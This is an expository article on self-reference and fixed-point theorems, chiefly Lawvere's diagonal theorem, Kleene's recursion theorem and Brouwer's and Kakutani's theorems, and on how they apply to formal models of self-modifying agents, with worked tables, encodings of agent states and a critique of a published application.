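# Self-reference and fixed-point theorems in formal models of self-modifying agents

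## Self-modifying agents, self-reference and fixed points: the background

A self-modifying agent is a system that can replace the rule by which it acts. A program that installs its own updates does this in a small way. Theorists study the extreme case, in which the agent can change any part of itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that this is possible because the agent is made of the same pieces as its surroundings, so it can alter its own parts as it alters anything else. They then ask how such an agent could be sure that it only changes itself in ways that help.

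A self-modifying agent can contain, read and edit a description of itself, and logicians have proved theorems about self-description since the 1930s. Many of these theorems state that some map has a fixed point, an object that the map leaves unchanged. Logicians developed them to study arithmetic and computation, but people who write about artificial agents now cite them too, either as limits on what an agent can do to itself or as guarantees.

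A small agent is enough to test such claims. It receives a question as text, prints yes or no, and keeps its answering rule in a file that it may overwrite. The file might first hold the rule "yes if the question has an even number of letters" and later a far more elaborate one. The *agent state* is everything about the agent that a self-modification may change, here the contents of the file. A *self-modification* is a map from agent states to the states that replace them. The *interpreter*, the machinery that reads the file and turns it into answers, stays fixed. Does any theorem about self-reference limit what this agent can become, or what it can know about itself?

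### Programs, functions and proofs

A program is a finite text, so we can list all the programs of a language, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and number them from 0. A program's number is its *index*, and $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. If the first program prints "no" on every input, then $\varphi_0$ is the constant function "no".

A computable function is *total* if its program halts on every input, and *partial* if the program may run forever on some. For example, a program that tries each whole number in turn until it finds one whose square equals the input halts on 9 but runs forever on 10. If the yes-or-no agent rewrites its rule carelessly, the new rule may answer some questions and run forever on others, and no one may notice until the agent is asked a question it can't answer.

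A *surjection* is a map that reaches every member of its target. The map from each index to the function with that index is a surjection onto the computable functions, because a function is computable if some program computes it. Each computable function has many indices, since adding idle instructions to a program gives a different program for the same function.

A *formal theory* consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. A sentence is *provable* in the theory if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps. For example, $2 + 2 = 4$ is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences have code numbers just as programs have indices, and checking a proof is a calculation, so "the sentence with code $n$ has a proof" is itself a statement of arithmetic, and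 a theory about numbers can contain sentences about its own proofs.

### The flip map

The fixed points of squaring are 0 and 1, the only real numbers it leaves unchanged. Whether a map has a fixed point depends on which objects it acts on. The running example of this is the *flip map*, the modification that reverses the agent's answer.

If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the flip map sends $t$ to $1 - t$ and has no fixed point on these two values. If the agent randomises, its behaviour on a question is its probability $p$ of answering yes. The flip map then sends $p$ to $1 - p$ and has a fixed point at $p = 1/2$. If the agent may also run forever, there is a third outcome, no answer, which the flip map leaves unchanged. Whether a modification has a fixed point therefore depends on the *encoding*, the choice of objects that represent agent states, behaviours and modifications. Much of the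 disagreement about what self-reference implies for agents comes from differences in that choice.

The flip map also gives a first example of how a limit arises. Suppose a program $P$ is a perfect predictor. It always halts, and given a question $x$ and the text $a$ of any agent that answers every question, it outputs the answer $P(a, x)$ that the agent will give. We can overwrite the small agent's file with the rule "on question $x$, run $P(x, x)$ and answer the opposite". Let $d$ be the text of the new agent. When given $d$ as a question, the new agent answers $1 - P(d, d)$. If the predictor is right, this answer equals $P(d, d)$. No yes-or-no value equals its own opposite, so the predictor is wrong about this agent.

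Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, proves the same fact in table form, showing that no total computable function of two arguments has every total computable yes-or-no function among its rows. The limit is on the predictor, since the agent answers every input. If the predictor is allowed to run forever on some inputs, then one does exist, because it can run the agent and wait for the answer.

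### Two families of fixed-point theorem

The theorem that unites these arguments uses the language of categories, but only a little of it is needed here. A *category* is a collection of objects and maps between them, such that maps compose and every object has an identity map. Sets with all functions form one category, and spaces with only the continuous maps form another, so the choice of category determines which maps are allowed. The *product* $A \times B$ contains the pairs of a member of $A$ and a member of $B$. If $A$ and $B$ are both $\{0, 1\}$, there are four pairs. The *function space* $B^A$ contains the category's maps from $A$ to $B$, and comes with an evaluation map that applies a function to an argument. In the category of sets, with $A$ and $B$ again equal to $\{0, 1\}$, it has four members. Higuchi writes them as 00, 01, 10 and 11, listing the value at 0 and then the value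 at 1, so the flip map is 10.

In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (2006, a reprint of his 1969 article), Lawvere proved that if a map from $A$ to $B^A$ reaches every admitted map from $A$ to $B$, then every admitted map from $B$ to itself has a fixed point. Here $A$ represents the codes and $B$ the values. Results of this kind are called diagonal theorems, after the step that applies each code to itself.

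Brouwer's theorem of 1911 is a different kind of fixed-point theorem. Every continuous map from a closed ball of any finite dimension into itself has a fixed point. (In one dimension, the ball is a line segment with its endpoints; in two, it is a disc with its boundary.) For the segment from 0 to 1, the graph of the map runs without a break from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal line on which output equals input. The theorem depends on both the continuity of the map and the choice of space. A discontinuous map of the segment can send every $p$ below $1/2$ to 1 and every other $p$ to 0, which leaves no point fixed. If the space is a circle, a slight rotation is continuous and moves every point.

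In 1941, Kakutani extended the theorem to maps that assign a set of permitted values to each point of a closed, bounded and convex region of a finite-dimensional space. A region is *convex* if it contains the segment between any two of its points. Each set of values must lie in the region and be non-empty and convex, and the map's graph must be closed, so that permitted values remain permitted in the limit. Some point then belongs to its own set of values. The jumping map just described can represent an agent that wants to prove a public forecast wrong. The agent answers yes if the forecast puts the probability of yes below $1/2$, answers no if the forecast is above $1/2$, and is indifferent at exactly $1/2$. If every probability of yes from 0 to 1 is permitted at $1/2$, Kakutani's hypotheses hold. The forecast $1/2$ is then a fixed point, since the agent may answer yes with probability $1/2$.

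Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map from a compact, convex set to itself, and Kakutani's extends this to set-valued maps on such a set, with a corresponding continuity condition. Neither theorem involves codes, programs or self-description. The diagonal theorems require that codes represent enough maps, and they need no notion of nearness. A diagonal proof constructs its fixed point by applying a suitable map to its own code, whereas Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists without giving a method for finding it.

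Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, sorts the theorems that recur in decision theory into the same two clusters. He groups the results behind Gödel's, Cantor's and Löb's theorems with Lawvere's theorem, and those that yield Nash equilibria (sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) and reflective oracles (randomised oracles that answer questions about machines that can query the same oracle) with Brouwer's. This sorting does not extend to all of mathematics. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, notes that many fixed-point theorems are not of the diagonal type, and leaves open whether one can characterise those that are self-referential.

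### Three things called a fixed point

In discussions of self-modifying agents, "fixed point" can mean a self-referring sentence or program, a program whose behaviour is unchanged by a rewrite, or an agent that has stopped changing. A theorem about one of these establishes nothing about another without further argument.

Self-reference in arithmetic rests on the diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that a formula $\alpha$ of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence $G$ that is provably equivalent, in the theory, to the sentence stating that $\alpha$ is true of the code of $G$. Higuchi notes that these two sentences need not be the same string of symbols. For programs, the counterpart is an index $q$ such that program number $q$ prints $q$ on every input. Yanofsky obtains von Neumann's self-reproducing machines in this way. An agent can therefore have its own complete text available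 without any circularity in its construction. This does not make the agent stable, because it may print its text and then overwrite it.

Kleene's recursion theorem uses the second sense. Let $f$ be any total computable function that maps the index of a program to the index of its replacement. Then some program $e$ satisfies
$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)},$$
which means that $e$ and its replacement halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there, though their texts may differ. For example, adding a comment line to every program changes every text but leaves behaviour the same. Higuchi uses the rewrite $f(n) = n + 1$, which maps no number to itself, but the theorem implies that two consecutive programs in the list compute the same function. The fixed point in Kleene's theorem is therefore *extensional*, meaning that it depends only on what a program does, not on its text.

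A self-modifying agent has stopped changing when applying its self-modification again leaves its state the same. A fixed point can exist without the agent ever reaching it. For example, an agent that answers yes with probability 0.3 and repeatedly applies the flip map alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, although $1/2$ is a fixed point. Conversely, an agent that deletes its own editing routine stops changing at once, and showing this requires no theorem of Lawvere, Kleene or Brouwer. Kleene's recursion theorem does not show that an agent eventually stops changing, so the claim that it guarantees a stable end to self-improvement needs a further argument.

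### A short history

In 1931 Gödel introduced the device on which the diagonal theorems of logic rest. He gave code numbers to sentences and proofs, and constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that sentence. To show that it cannot prove the negation either, Gödel assumed something more, roughly that whenever the theory proves that a number with some checkable property exists, such a number exists. Rosser later refined the argument so that it needs only consistency. In 1938 Kleene published the recursion theorem, which extended self-reference from sentences to programs. In 1955 Löb showed that a theory can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" only for sentences $P$ that it already proves.

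The resemblance between these arguments and the older ones of Cantor and Russell was already well known when Lawvere gave it a mathematical form, in a paper presented at a conference in Seattle in 1968 and published the next year. Lawvere recalled in 2006 that he had wanted to demystify Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Tarski's work on truth by deriving both from some very simple algebra. According to Yanofsky, many people inside and outside category theory overlooked the paper, so Yanofsky restated it using only sets and functions to reach more readers. He concedes that the language of sets tends to hide a restriction that the positive form of the theorem needs. Every set with two or more elements has a function to itself without a fixed point, so the positive form is useful only when structure limits which functions are allowed.

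Later work turned to artificial agents. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. He acknowledged that it must forgo every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, modelled agents that approve the construction of closely similar agents, which approve the next in turn. The most direct formalism ran into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle, which arises for agents that must prove their actions good. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents that reason with probabilities escape this obstacle, and they sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

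On 31 March 2017 Garrabrant posed the open problem that connects the two families of theorem. He asked whether there is a space of agents with a continuous surjection onto the continuous policies on that same space. A policy here assigns to each observed agent a probability of taking one of two actions. If such a space exists, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow from Lawvere's.

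## Lawvere's theorem and the hypotheses to check before using it

Lawvere's theorem is easiest to see in a table. Each agent in some collection has a code, and the codes label both the rows and the columns. The entry in row $a$ and column $x$ is agent $a$'s answer when given the code $x$. Each row lists one agent's answers on the codes of all the agents, including its own.

As before, $A$ is the set of codes and $B$ is the set of values. The interpreter is a map $f$ from $A$ to $B^A$, so $f(a)(x)$ is the entry in row $a$ and column $x$. By Lawvere's theorem for sets, if every function from $A$ to $B$ equals $f(a)$ for some code $a$, then every function $t$ from $B$ to $B$ has a fixed point. The "if" part is the *representation hypothesis*, the assumption that every admitted map has a code. Here the admitted maps are all functions from $A$ to $B$, but other settings admit fewer.

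### The proof

1. Apply each code to itself. This gives the map $d(a) = f(a)(a)$, whose values are the entries on the table's *diagonal*.
2. Take any admitted map $t$ from $B$ to $B$.
3. Form the modified diagonal $g(a) = t(f(a)(a))$, which is a map from $A$ to $B$.
4. By the representation hypothesis, $g$ has a code. Call it $c$, so that $f(c)(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $A$.
5. Set $x = c$. Then $f(c)(c) = g(c) = t(f(c)(c))$, so the value $f(c)(c)$ is a fixed point of $t$.

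Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, trace the argument to two descriptions of $g$. Line 3 defines $g$ by a formula and line 4 describes it by a code, and the two must agree at the input $c$. The construction isn't circular, because line 3 defines $g$ without mentioning $c$.

A small table shows what happens when the hypothesis fails. Three yes-or-no agents have the codes 0, 1 and 2, and an output of 1 means yes.

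| | input 0 | input 1 | input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0. The flip map turns it into 1, 0, 1, which matches no agent in the table, because agent 0 differs from it at input 0, agent 1 at input 1 and agent 2 at input 2. Suppose we add a fourth agent that answers 1, 0, 1 on the first three inputs. It must also answer on input 3, its own code, and the flipped diagonal of the larger table has the opposite answer there. Higuchi makes the same point about larger tables in general, where each new row differs from the flipped diagonal at its own diagonal entry. Counting is enough to show that three agents can't cover the eight possible rows, but the diagonal argument also identifies a missing row and works for infinite tables.

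By Lawvere's theorem, if every admitted map has a code, then every admitted $t$ has a fixed point. We can also use the contrapositive. If some admitted $t$ has no fixed point, as with the flip map on $\{0, 1\}$, then some admitted map has no code.

Cantor's theorem is the classic example of the second use. It states that no function $q$ from a set $A$ to the subsets of $A$ reaches every subset. To derive it, let $f(a)(x)$ be 1 if $x$ belongs to $q(a)$ and 0 if it doesn't. Every function from $A$ to $\{0, 1\}$ marks out the members of some subset. So if $q$ reached every subset, every such function would have a code, and the flip map would have a fixed point. It has none, so $q$ misses a subset. The proof also identifies a missed subset, the set $D$ of all $x$ that do not belong to $q(x)$. In the table above, $q(0) = \{1, 2\}$, $q(1) = \{0, 1\}$ and $q(2)$ is empty, so $D = \{0, 2\}$.

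Cantor's theorem implies that there are yes-or-no rules on the whole numbers that the small agent's file cannot hold, whatever language the interpreter reads. We can number the file's possible contents, just as we can number programs, but no numbering covers all such rules. Russell's paradox comes from the same calculation. If the rows and columns stand for sets, and an entry is 1 when the column's set is a member of the row's set, then the flipped diagonal describes the sets that are not members of themselves. A contradiction follows only if we assume that this description defines a set.

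### Sets leave room for only one value

Someone who wants the theorem to guarantee a fixed agent state might use agent states as both the codes and the values. The hypothesis then requires a function from the set $X$ of agent states onto the set of all functions from $X$ to $X$. In the category of sets, such a function exists only if $X$ has exactly one element.

To see why, suppose $X$ has two different elements $b_0$ and $b_1$. Let $t$ send $b_0$ to $b_1$ and every other element to $b_0$. Then $t$ has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem the required function can't exist. If $X$ is empty, there is still one function from $X$ to itself, the empty one, but no element of $X$ to serve as its code. That leaves the one-element set, where the hypothesis holds and the conclusion is trivial.

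For sets with all their functions, only the second use has content, and the first needs the restriction on maps that Yanofsky pointed out. Higuchi gives an example where codes and values are both sets of whole numbers. Each number in a code stands for an instruction of the form "once the input contains these finitely many numbers, output $n$". Instruction 14 is "always output 4", and instruction 98 is "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The code $\{14, 98\}$ turns the input $\{1, 2\}$ into $\{4, 7\}$ and the input $\{1\}$ into $\{4\}$. Applied to itself, it gives $\{4\}$.

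In this example, a map is admitted if enlarging the input never removes an output number and each output number depends on only finitely many input numbers. Every admitted map has a code, which is the set of all instructions that are correct for it. By Lawvere's theorem, every admitted map therefore has a fixed point, even though there are infinitely many values. The natural counterpart of the flip map is the complement, which outputs exactly the numbers that the input lacks. The complement has no fixed point, but it isn't admitted, because enlarging its input removes output numbers.

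### The statement for categories

The version for categories covers both settings. It requires finite products, meaning a product $A \times B$ for any two objects and a *terminal object* $1$, to which every object has exactly one map. In sets, any one-element set is terminal. A *point* of $A$ is a map from $1$ to $A$, which in sets picks out an element of $A$. The interpreter is now a single map $E$ from $A \times A$ to $B$, corresponding to the whole table.

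Call $E$ *weakly point-surjective* if for every map $h$ from $A$ to $B$ there is a point $a$ of $A$ such that
$$E \circ \langle a, x \rangle = h \circ x \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ of } A.$$
Lawvere's theorem states that if $E$ is weakly point-surjective, every map $t$ from $B$ to $B$ has a point $b$ with $t \circ b = b$. The proof has the same five lines, with the diagonal formed by the map from $A$ to $A \times A$ that duplicates its input. The fixed point is $b = E \circ \langle c, c \rangle$.

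The condition concerns only values at points. A stronger condition would require row $a$ and $h$ to be equal as whole maps, and Higuchi shows why the two conditions can differ. Take a set with three members, $*$, $a$ and $b$, together with a symmetry that swaps $a$ and $b$, and admit only maps that respect the symmetry. A point must then pick out a member that the swap leaves in place, and $*$ is the only one. The map that sends all three members to 0 therefore agrees at every point with the map that sends $*$ to 0 and both $a$ and $b$ to 1, although the two maps are different. If these maps were two agents, an examiner who could pose only questions that correspond to points would never tell them apart.

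Lawvere's theorem needs only the weaker condition, since line 5 uses the code at a single point. In sets the two conditions are equivalent. Roberts adds in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* that we can treat maps that agree at all points as equal without loss of generality, because the theorem mentions only points. On this view, Yanofsky's presentation with structured sets is as general as Lawvere's with categories. Someone who wants to conclude that an agent's code captures a whole map, and not just its values at points, has to prove the stronger condition separately.

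An approximate version of either condition is not enough. A counterexample in nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* takes the whole numbers as codes and the points of a circle as values, so a row is an infinite sequence of points on the circle. We can list such sequences, one for each whole number, so that for any sequence and any finite set of places, some sequence on the list is as close as we like to it at those places. Yet a quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point. The modified diagonal differs from the $n$th sequence by a quarter turn at place $n$, so it isn't on the list. Proving that a class of agents can approximate every policy therefore doesn't establish Lawvere's hypothesis.

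### Five questions for an agent model

Each line of the proof uses something that a model of a self-modifying agent may lack. Anyone applying the theorem to such a model should be able to answer five questions, numbered to match the lines.

1. What are the codes? Line 1 gives an agent its own code as input, so every code must also be a possible input. The small yes-or-no agent qualifies, because its file and its questions are both texts. A thermostat that receives only temperatures does not, unless some temperatures stand for thermostat settings. The inputs may form a different collection from the codes, as Roberts shows in a variation on Yanofsky's version, provided that every code has at least one input that stands for it.

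2. Which maps does the model admit? Line 2 takes $t$ from this class, and line 4 needs codes for the maps from $A$ to $B$ in the same class. "All functions", "all computable functions" and "all continuous functions" lead to different conclusions. If the values are only yes and no and the model admits the flip map, the representation hypothesis fails for any choice of codes, as long as line 3 is sound.

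3. Is the modified diagonal an admitted map? Line 3 assumes *closure*, which means that applying a code to itself and then modifying the result gives another admitted map. In a category this is automatic once the interpreter $E$ is itself an admitted map. It can fail when only the individual rows are admitted. The programs that answer yes or no to every question are an example. Every total computable yes-or-no function has a code among them, but by the argument that ruled out a perfect predictor, no program that always halts computes their flipped diagonal.

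4. Does every admitted map have a code? Line 4 needs one code that is right on all inputs. It is easy to prove something weaker by accident, namely that for each input some code gives the right answer there. Two agents are enough for that, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no.

5. What does the fixed point mean? Line 5 produces one member of $B$, and "fixed" means that $t$ sends this member to something equal to it, in whatever sense of equality the model uses. For numbers that is ordinary equality. For programs it may be sameness of behaviour, as in Kleene's recursion theorem.

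The answers to the first four questions determine whether a fixed point exists. Writers on agents most often leave out the fifth question, whose answer limits what they can conclude.

The fixed point need not be unique. In the example with sets of whole numbers, the map that adds 0 to its input set fixes every set that already contains 0. The theorem also gives a fixed point for each $t$ separately, but not a single admitted map that takes any $t$ and returns a fixed point of it. To get such a map, Higuchi and Roberts both also assume that there is an admitted map that finds the codes.

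The fixed point need not be stable either. Suppose an agent's behaviour is a probability $p$ and its self-modification replaces $p$ by $p^2$. Both 0 and 1 are fixed, but an agent that starts at 0.99 moves away from 1 with every step and approaches 0. The fixed point may also be undesirable. If a modification replaces every behaviour with the same harmful behaviour, that behaviour is its fixed point.

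The most common mistake is to conclude that an agent is fixed when the theorem only shows that a value is. The fixed point is an entry in the table, the value that agent $c$ gives on its own code. If $B$ contains answers, the fixed point is an answer. A modification that edits the file may still change the text of every agent, including $c$, because $t$ acts on $B$ and the files are members of $A$. The theorem gives a fixed agent state only if the values are agent states. As shown above, this is impossible for sets with more than one element unless the model restricts the maps it admits.

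### How far the hypotheses can be weakened

Line 4 uses a code for only one map, the modified diagonal. Roberts states the theorem in that form, requiring only a code for $t(f(a)(a))$ for a given $t$. An agent model can therefore have a fixed point for one particular modification even if many maps have no code. This is often easier to show than that every map has a code, because one can try to write down the one code needed.

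Abramsky and Zvesper weaken the hypothesis further. They call a table "very weakly" point-surjective if for every map $h$ there is a code $c$ with $f(c)(c) = h(c)$, so $f(c)$ need only agree with $h$ at $c$ itself. This is still sufficient, but for the modified diagonal the condition becomes $f(c)(c) = t(f(c)(c))$, which is already the conclusion of the theorem. The hypothesis can't be weakened any more, and all the work in applying the theorem goes into showing that such a code exists.

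The theorem also needs less structure around the codes than Lawvere assumed. The proof requires only a way to duplicate an input. It never extracts one component from a pair, as Roberts observes, and it never regroups pairs of pairs. His example allows only those functions between countably infinite sets that send finitely many inputs to each output. Lawvere's version doesn't apply there, because infinitely many pairs share the same first component, so extracting that component is not an allowed function. The diagonal argument still applies, because if $F$ is an allowed table of whole numbers, then $F(a, a) + 1$ is an allowed function and differs from every row. Duplication is still necessary, since line 1 has no meaning without it.

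The codes can describe more than one agent. In game theory, Brandenburger and Keisler found a paradox about two players, Ann and Bob, whose possible states of mind include beliefs about each other. In a given state, Ann *believes* a property of Bob's states if every state she considers possible for him has it. She *assumes* the property if the states she considers possible are exactly those that have it. Abramsky and Zvesper reduce the paradox to Lawvere's theorem by combining the two players' beliefs into one table. The entry in row $x$ and column $x'$ is 1 if Ann, in state $x$, considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers $x'$ possible for her.

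Suppose that for every property $p$ of Ann's states there is a state $x_0$ in which she considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes $p$. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible in $x_0$, Bob considers exactly those of her states with property $p$ possible. So the entry in row $x_0$ and column $x_0$ is 1 exactly when $x_0$ has property $p$, which is the very weak condition. Now let $p$ be the property of having a 0 on the diagonal. The diagonal entry for $x_0$ would have to be 1 exactly when it is 0, so the assumption about Ann's beliefs is false. The limit that applies to one agent who models itself therefore also applies to two agents who model each other.

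The paradox can be avoided as with the sets of whole numbers, by keeping the self-reference and removing the flip. Abramsky and Zvesper construct models in which the players can assume every property in a restricted class. In several of these models, the class is closed under "and", "or", quantifiers, "believes" and "assumes". The flipped diagonal needs negation, so a class of properties built without negation need not contain it.

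### A published use: radical transparency

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, apply Lawvere's theorem to institutions that disclose information about themselves. They represent disclosure followed by people's response as a map $F$ from a space $X$ of states to itself. They conclude that any sufficiently expressive disclosure mechanism has a state that $F$ leaves unchanged, which they call "the inevitability of reflexive outcomes".

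The conclusion is false in a simple case. Suppose either a bridge or a tunnel is crowded, a radio station announces which, and all the drivers who hear it take the other route the next day. $F$ swaps the two states, so neither is an equilibrium. For Lawvere's theorem to give an equilibrium, one of its hypotheses must exclude this case, so it helps to check which hypotheses the paper states.

Alpay and Alakkad's paper states two different versions of the theorem. In the preliminaries, they assume only that there is some map $e$ from $X$ to $X^X$, without requiring it to reach every map from $X$ to $X$. An example of Higuchi's shows that this is not enough. Let $X = \{0, 1\}$, and let code 0 stand for the identity map and code 1 for the flip map. This defines a map from $X$ to $X^X$, but the flip map has no fixed point. The diagonal $e(x)(x)$ is 0 for both values of $x$, so flipping it gives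 the constant map 1, which has no code.

The paper's main theorem does require $e$ to be point-surjective, but the domain of $e$ is the terminal object $1$ instead of $X$. In sets, such an $e$ selects a single map from $X$ to itself. It is therefore point-surjective only if there is just one such map, which means that $X$ has at most one element. If $X$ is empty, the theorem is false because there is no state to be fixed. If $X$ has one element, disclosure cannot change the state. The paper nevertheless names the category of sets as a setting for the theorem and draws its illustrating diagram in that category.

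The proof sketch doesn't repair this. It assumes without proof that the map selected by $e$ leaves some state unchanged, which is an instance of what the theorem is supposed to prove. If $e$ selects the flip map, there is no such state. In terms of the five questions, the paper never gives a code for the modified diagonal, so line 4 of the proof is missing.

Alpay and Alakkad also mention categories of domains, which include the example with sets of whole numbers. These categories have a correct version of the theorem, in which an interpreter from $X$ to $X^X$ reaches every admitted map. Applying it would require showing that disclosure and response are admitted maps, and therefore that additional information never leads people to withdraw an earlier response. The drivers violate this condition, as would anyone who changes their mind in response to news.

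The paper's other theorem about self-reference also needs a correction. It states that no consistent theory that can represent its own syntax has a transparency predicate with two properties: whatever it marks as disclosed is true, and every sentence is either disclosed or not. But a predicate that marks nothing as disclosed has both properties. The proof relies on an unstated third property, that every true sentence is disclosed. With that property added, the result is essentially Tarski's, and Higuchi gives an exact form. If a consistent theory extends Peano arithmetic, it has no formula $T$ such that, for every sentence $H$ of its language, the theory proves that $T$ holds of the code of $H$ if and only if $H$. It is therefore possible for an institution to disclose only truths about itself, but it can't have a predicate in its own language that provably matches the truth of every sentence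 in that language.

Two results in the paper still hold because they don't depend on Lawvere's theorem. The first concerns policies under which knowing more never leads to disclosing less. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which guarantees fixed points for all order-preserving maps on a complete lattice, gives such a policy a smallest and a largest stable state of disclosure. Alpay and Alakkad add that the smallest carries the least risk, which follows almost directly from their assumption that risk never falls as disclosure grows. The second result is that disclosure and response have an equilibrium wherever Kakutani's hypotheses hold. They hold for the drivers if the state is the share who take the bridge and each driver prefers the less crowded route. One half is then a fixed point, as it is for the public forecast that an agent wants to prove wrong, and the radio can announce an even split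 without making it false.

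## How to encode an agent and its self-modifications

Applying a theorem about self-reference to an agent requires first choosing an encoding, and four are common. All four can encode the yes-or-no agent, which starts with the rule "yes if the question has an even number of letters" and then applies the flip map.

### Four encodings of one agent

An agent's state can be encoded as the index $e$ of its current program, and a self-modification as a total computable function from indices to indices. For example, the flip map sends $e$ to the index of the program "run program $e$ and print the opposite answer". Whether this map has a fixed point depends on whether we identify agents by their program text or by the function they compute. The flip map makes every text longer, so no text is a fixed point. But a program that never answers any question computes the same function after it is flipped,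 so that function is a fixed point.

The agent state can be a **policy**, the function from questions to answers, without any program text. A self-modification is then a map from policies to policies, and two states are the same agent if they agree on every question. Not every rewrite of programs gives such a map. For example, replacing program $n$ by program $n + 1$ does not, because the function of program $n$ doesn't determine the function of program $n + 1$. If it did, the list of functions would start to repeat once any function had appeared twice, so it would contain only finitely many functions, but it contains infinitely many.

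An agent can be encoded as a theory. Its state is a list of axioms, and a self-modification changes the list. The agent answers yes to a question $q$ if it can prove the sentence $Y(q)$, and no if it can prove "not $Y(q)$". Its first axiom is that $Y(q)$ holds exactly when $q$ has an even number of letters. The flip map replaces $Y$ by "not $Y$" in every axiom. Two states can count as the same agent if they have the same axioms, or if they have the same theorems. If the flip map leaves a consistent theory's theorems unchanged, the agent cannot answer any question. If the theory proved $Y(q)$ or "not $Y(q)$", the flipped theory would prove the opposite. Since both theories have the same theorems, the original would prove both sentences and be inconsistent.

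An agent can be encoded as a **memory content**, with a fixed program. A transition rule maps the current memory content and an observation to an action and the next memory content. One bit $b$ is enough for the example. The agent answers by the even-letters rule if $b = 0$ and gives the opposite answer if $b = 1$. The flip map changes the bit. *Universal coalgebra* (Rutten, 2000) similarly treats an automaton as a set of states with one function that gives each state's output and its successor for each input. Such a system is a *coalgebra*. A *homomorphism* between two coalgebras is a map of states that preserves outputs and successors, so a state and its image always behave alike.

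| encoding | agent state | flip map | same agent | what the flip map leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| program index | index $e$ of the even-letters program | $e$ becomes the index of "run $e$, print the opposite" | same text, or same function | no text; the function that never gives an answer |
| policy | function $\pi$ from questions to $\{0, 1\}$ | $\pi$ becomes $1 - \pi$ | same answer to every question | nothing; if $\pi$ gives probabilities, the policy that is $1/2$ everywhere |
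| theory | axioms, including the even-letters axiom for $Y$ | $Y$ becomes "not $Y$" | same axioms, or same theorems | among consistent theories, only ones that answer no question |
| memory content | bit $b = 0$ | $b$ becomes $1 - b$ | same bit, or same answers from now on | nothing |

The claim "the agent has a fixed point" may therefore be true in one row and false in another, even for the same machine and modification.

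### A policy that chooses the next policy

In the policy encoding above, something outside the policy applies the modification. To put the choice inside the policy, we can let it output its own successor. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define a self-modifying policy in this way. It receives the latest observation and outputs an action together with the policy to use at the next step. If we ignore randomness and limits on computation, the set $P$ of policies must satisfy
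$$P = (\text{Action} \times P)^{\text{Observation}}.$$

This equation has a solution even though $P$ appears in its own definition, and we can find it by unfolding the equation. Suppose there are only two observations, 0 for a question with an even number of letters and 1 for an odd number. A policy $p$ then consists of two pairs, $(a_0, p_0)$ and $(a_1, p_1)$, where $a_i$ is the action on observation $i$ and $p_i$ is the next policy. Each of $p_0$ and $p_1$ consists of two more pairs, which give actions for the observation sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11. Step $n$ of the unfolding adds $2^n$ actions. The policy therefore determines a function $F$ that assigns an action to every non-empty finite sequence of observations.

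Conversely, any such function $F$ gives two pairs, $(a_0, F_0)$ and $(a_1, F_1)$, where $a_i = F(i)$ and the next policy $F_i$ is defined by
$$F_i(w) = F(iw),$$
where $iw$ is the sequence $w$ with $i$ put in front. We can recover $F$ from these pairs, so functions and pairs of pairs correspond one to one. The functions from non-empty observation sequences to actions therefore solve the equation, with "=" meaning this correspondence.

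Rutten (2007), in *Coalgebraic Foundations of Linear Systems*, describes the same set as the *causal* functions from infinite input streams to infinite output streams, those whose $n$th output depends only on the first $n$ inputs. This set is the *final coalgebra* for systems of this type, meaning every such system has exactly one homomorphism into it. The homomorphism sends each state to its complete table of future actions, so two states have the same image exactly when they produce the same actions for every sequence of observations.

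The equation has other solutions, including the empty set and the set of behaviours that finite-state machines can produce. The final coalgebra is the solution that contains every behaviour.

An agent that flips its rule after each question can be encoded this way. Let $p$ answer by the even-letters rule and select $q$ as its successor, and let $q$ give the opposite answers and select $p$. Starting from $p$, the agent answers three even-length questions in a row with yes, no, yes. A single function $F$ gives these answers by applying the even-letters rule when the sequence of questions has odd length and the opposite rule when it has even length.

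### When policies are also inputs

The solution works because $P$ appears only among the outputs. Suppose that the agent also reads a policy before it acts, perhaps its own current one. The equation becomes
$$P = (\text{Action} \times P)^{\text{Observation} \times P}.$$

If there are at least two actions, no set satisfies the equation. The empty set does not, because the right-hand side would then have one member, the empty function. If $P$ is not empty, fix an observation $o$ and a policy $p_0$, and let $g$ be any function from $P$ to $\{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$. The right-hand side contains a policy that, on receiving $o$ and a policy $q$, outputs $g(q)$ and selects $p_0$. So if $P$ satisfied the equation, its members would yield every yes-or-no function on $P$, which Cantor's theorem rules out.

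An agent that remembers its own modifications faces the same obstacle. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) let a policy act on the whole history of actions and observations. Each action includes the choice of the next policy, so a history contains policies. They avoid the contradiction by having the agent choose from a set of *names*, with a map $\iota$ from names to policies determining which policy it will follow. They suggest strings as a natural choice for the names and a program interpreter for $\iota$.

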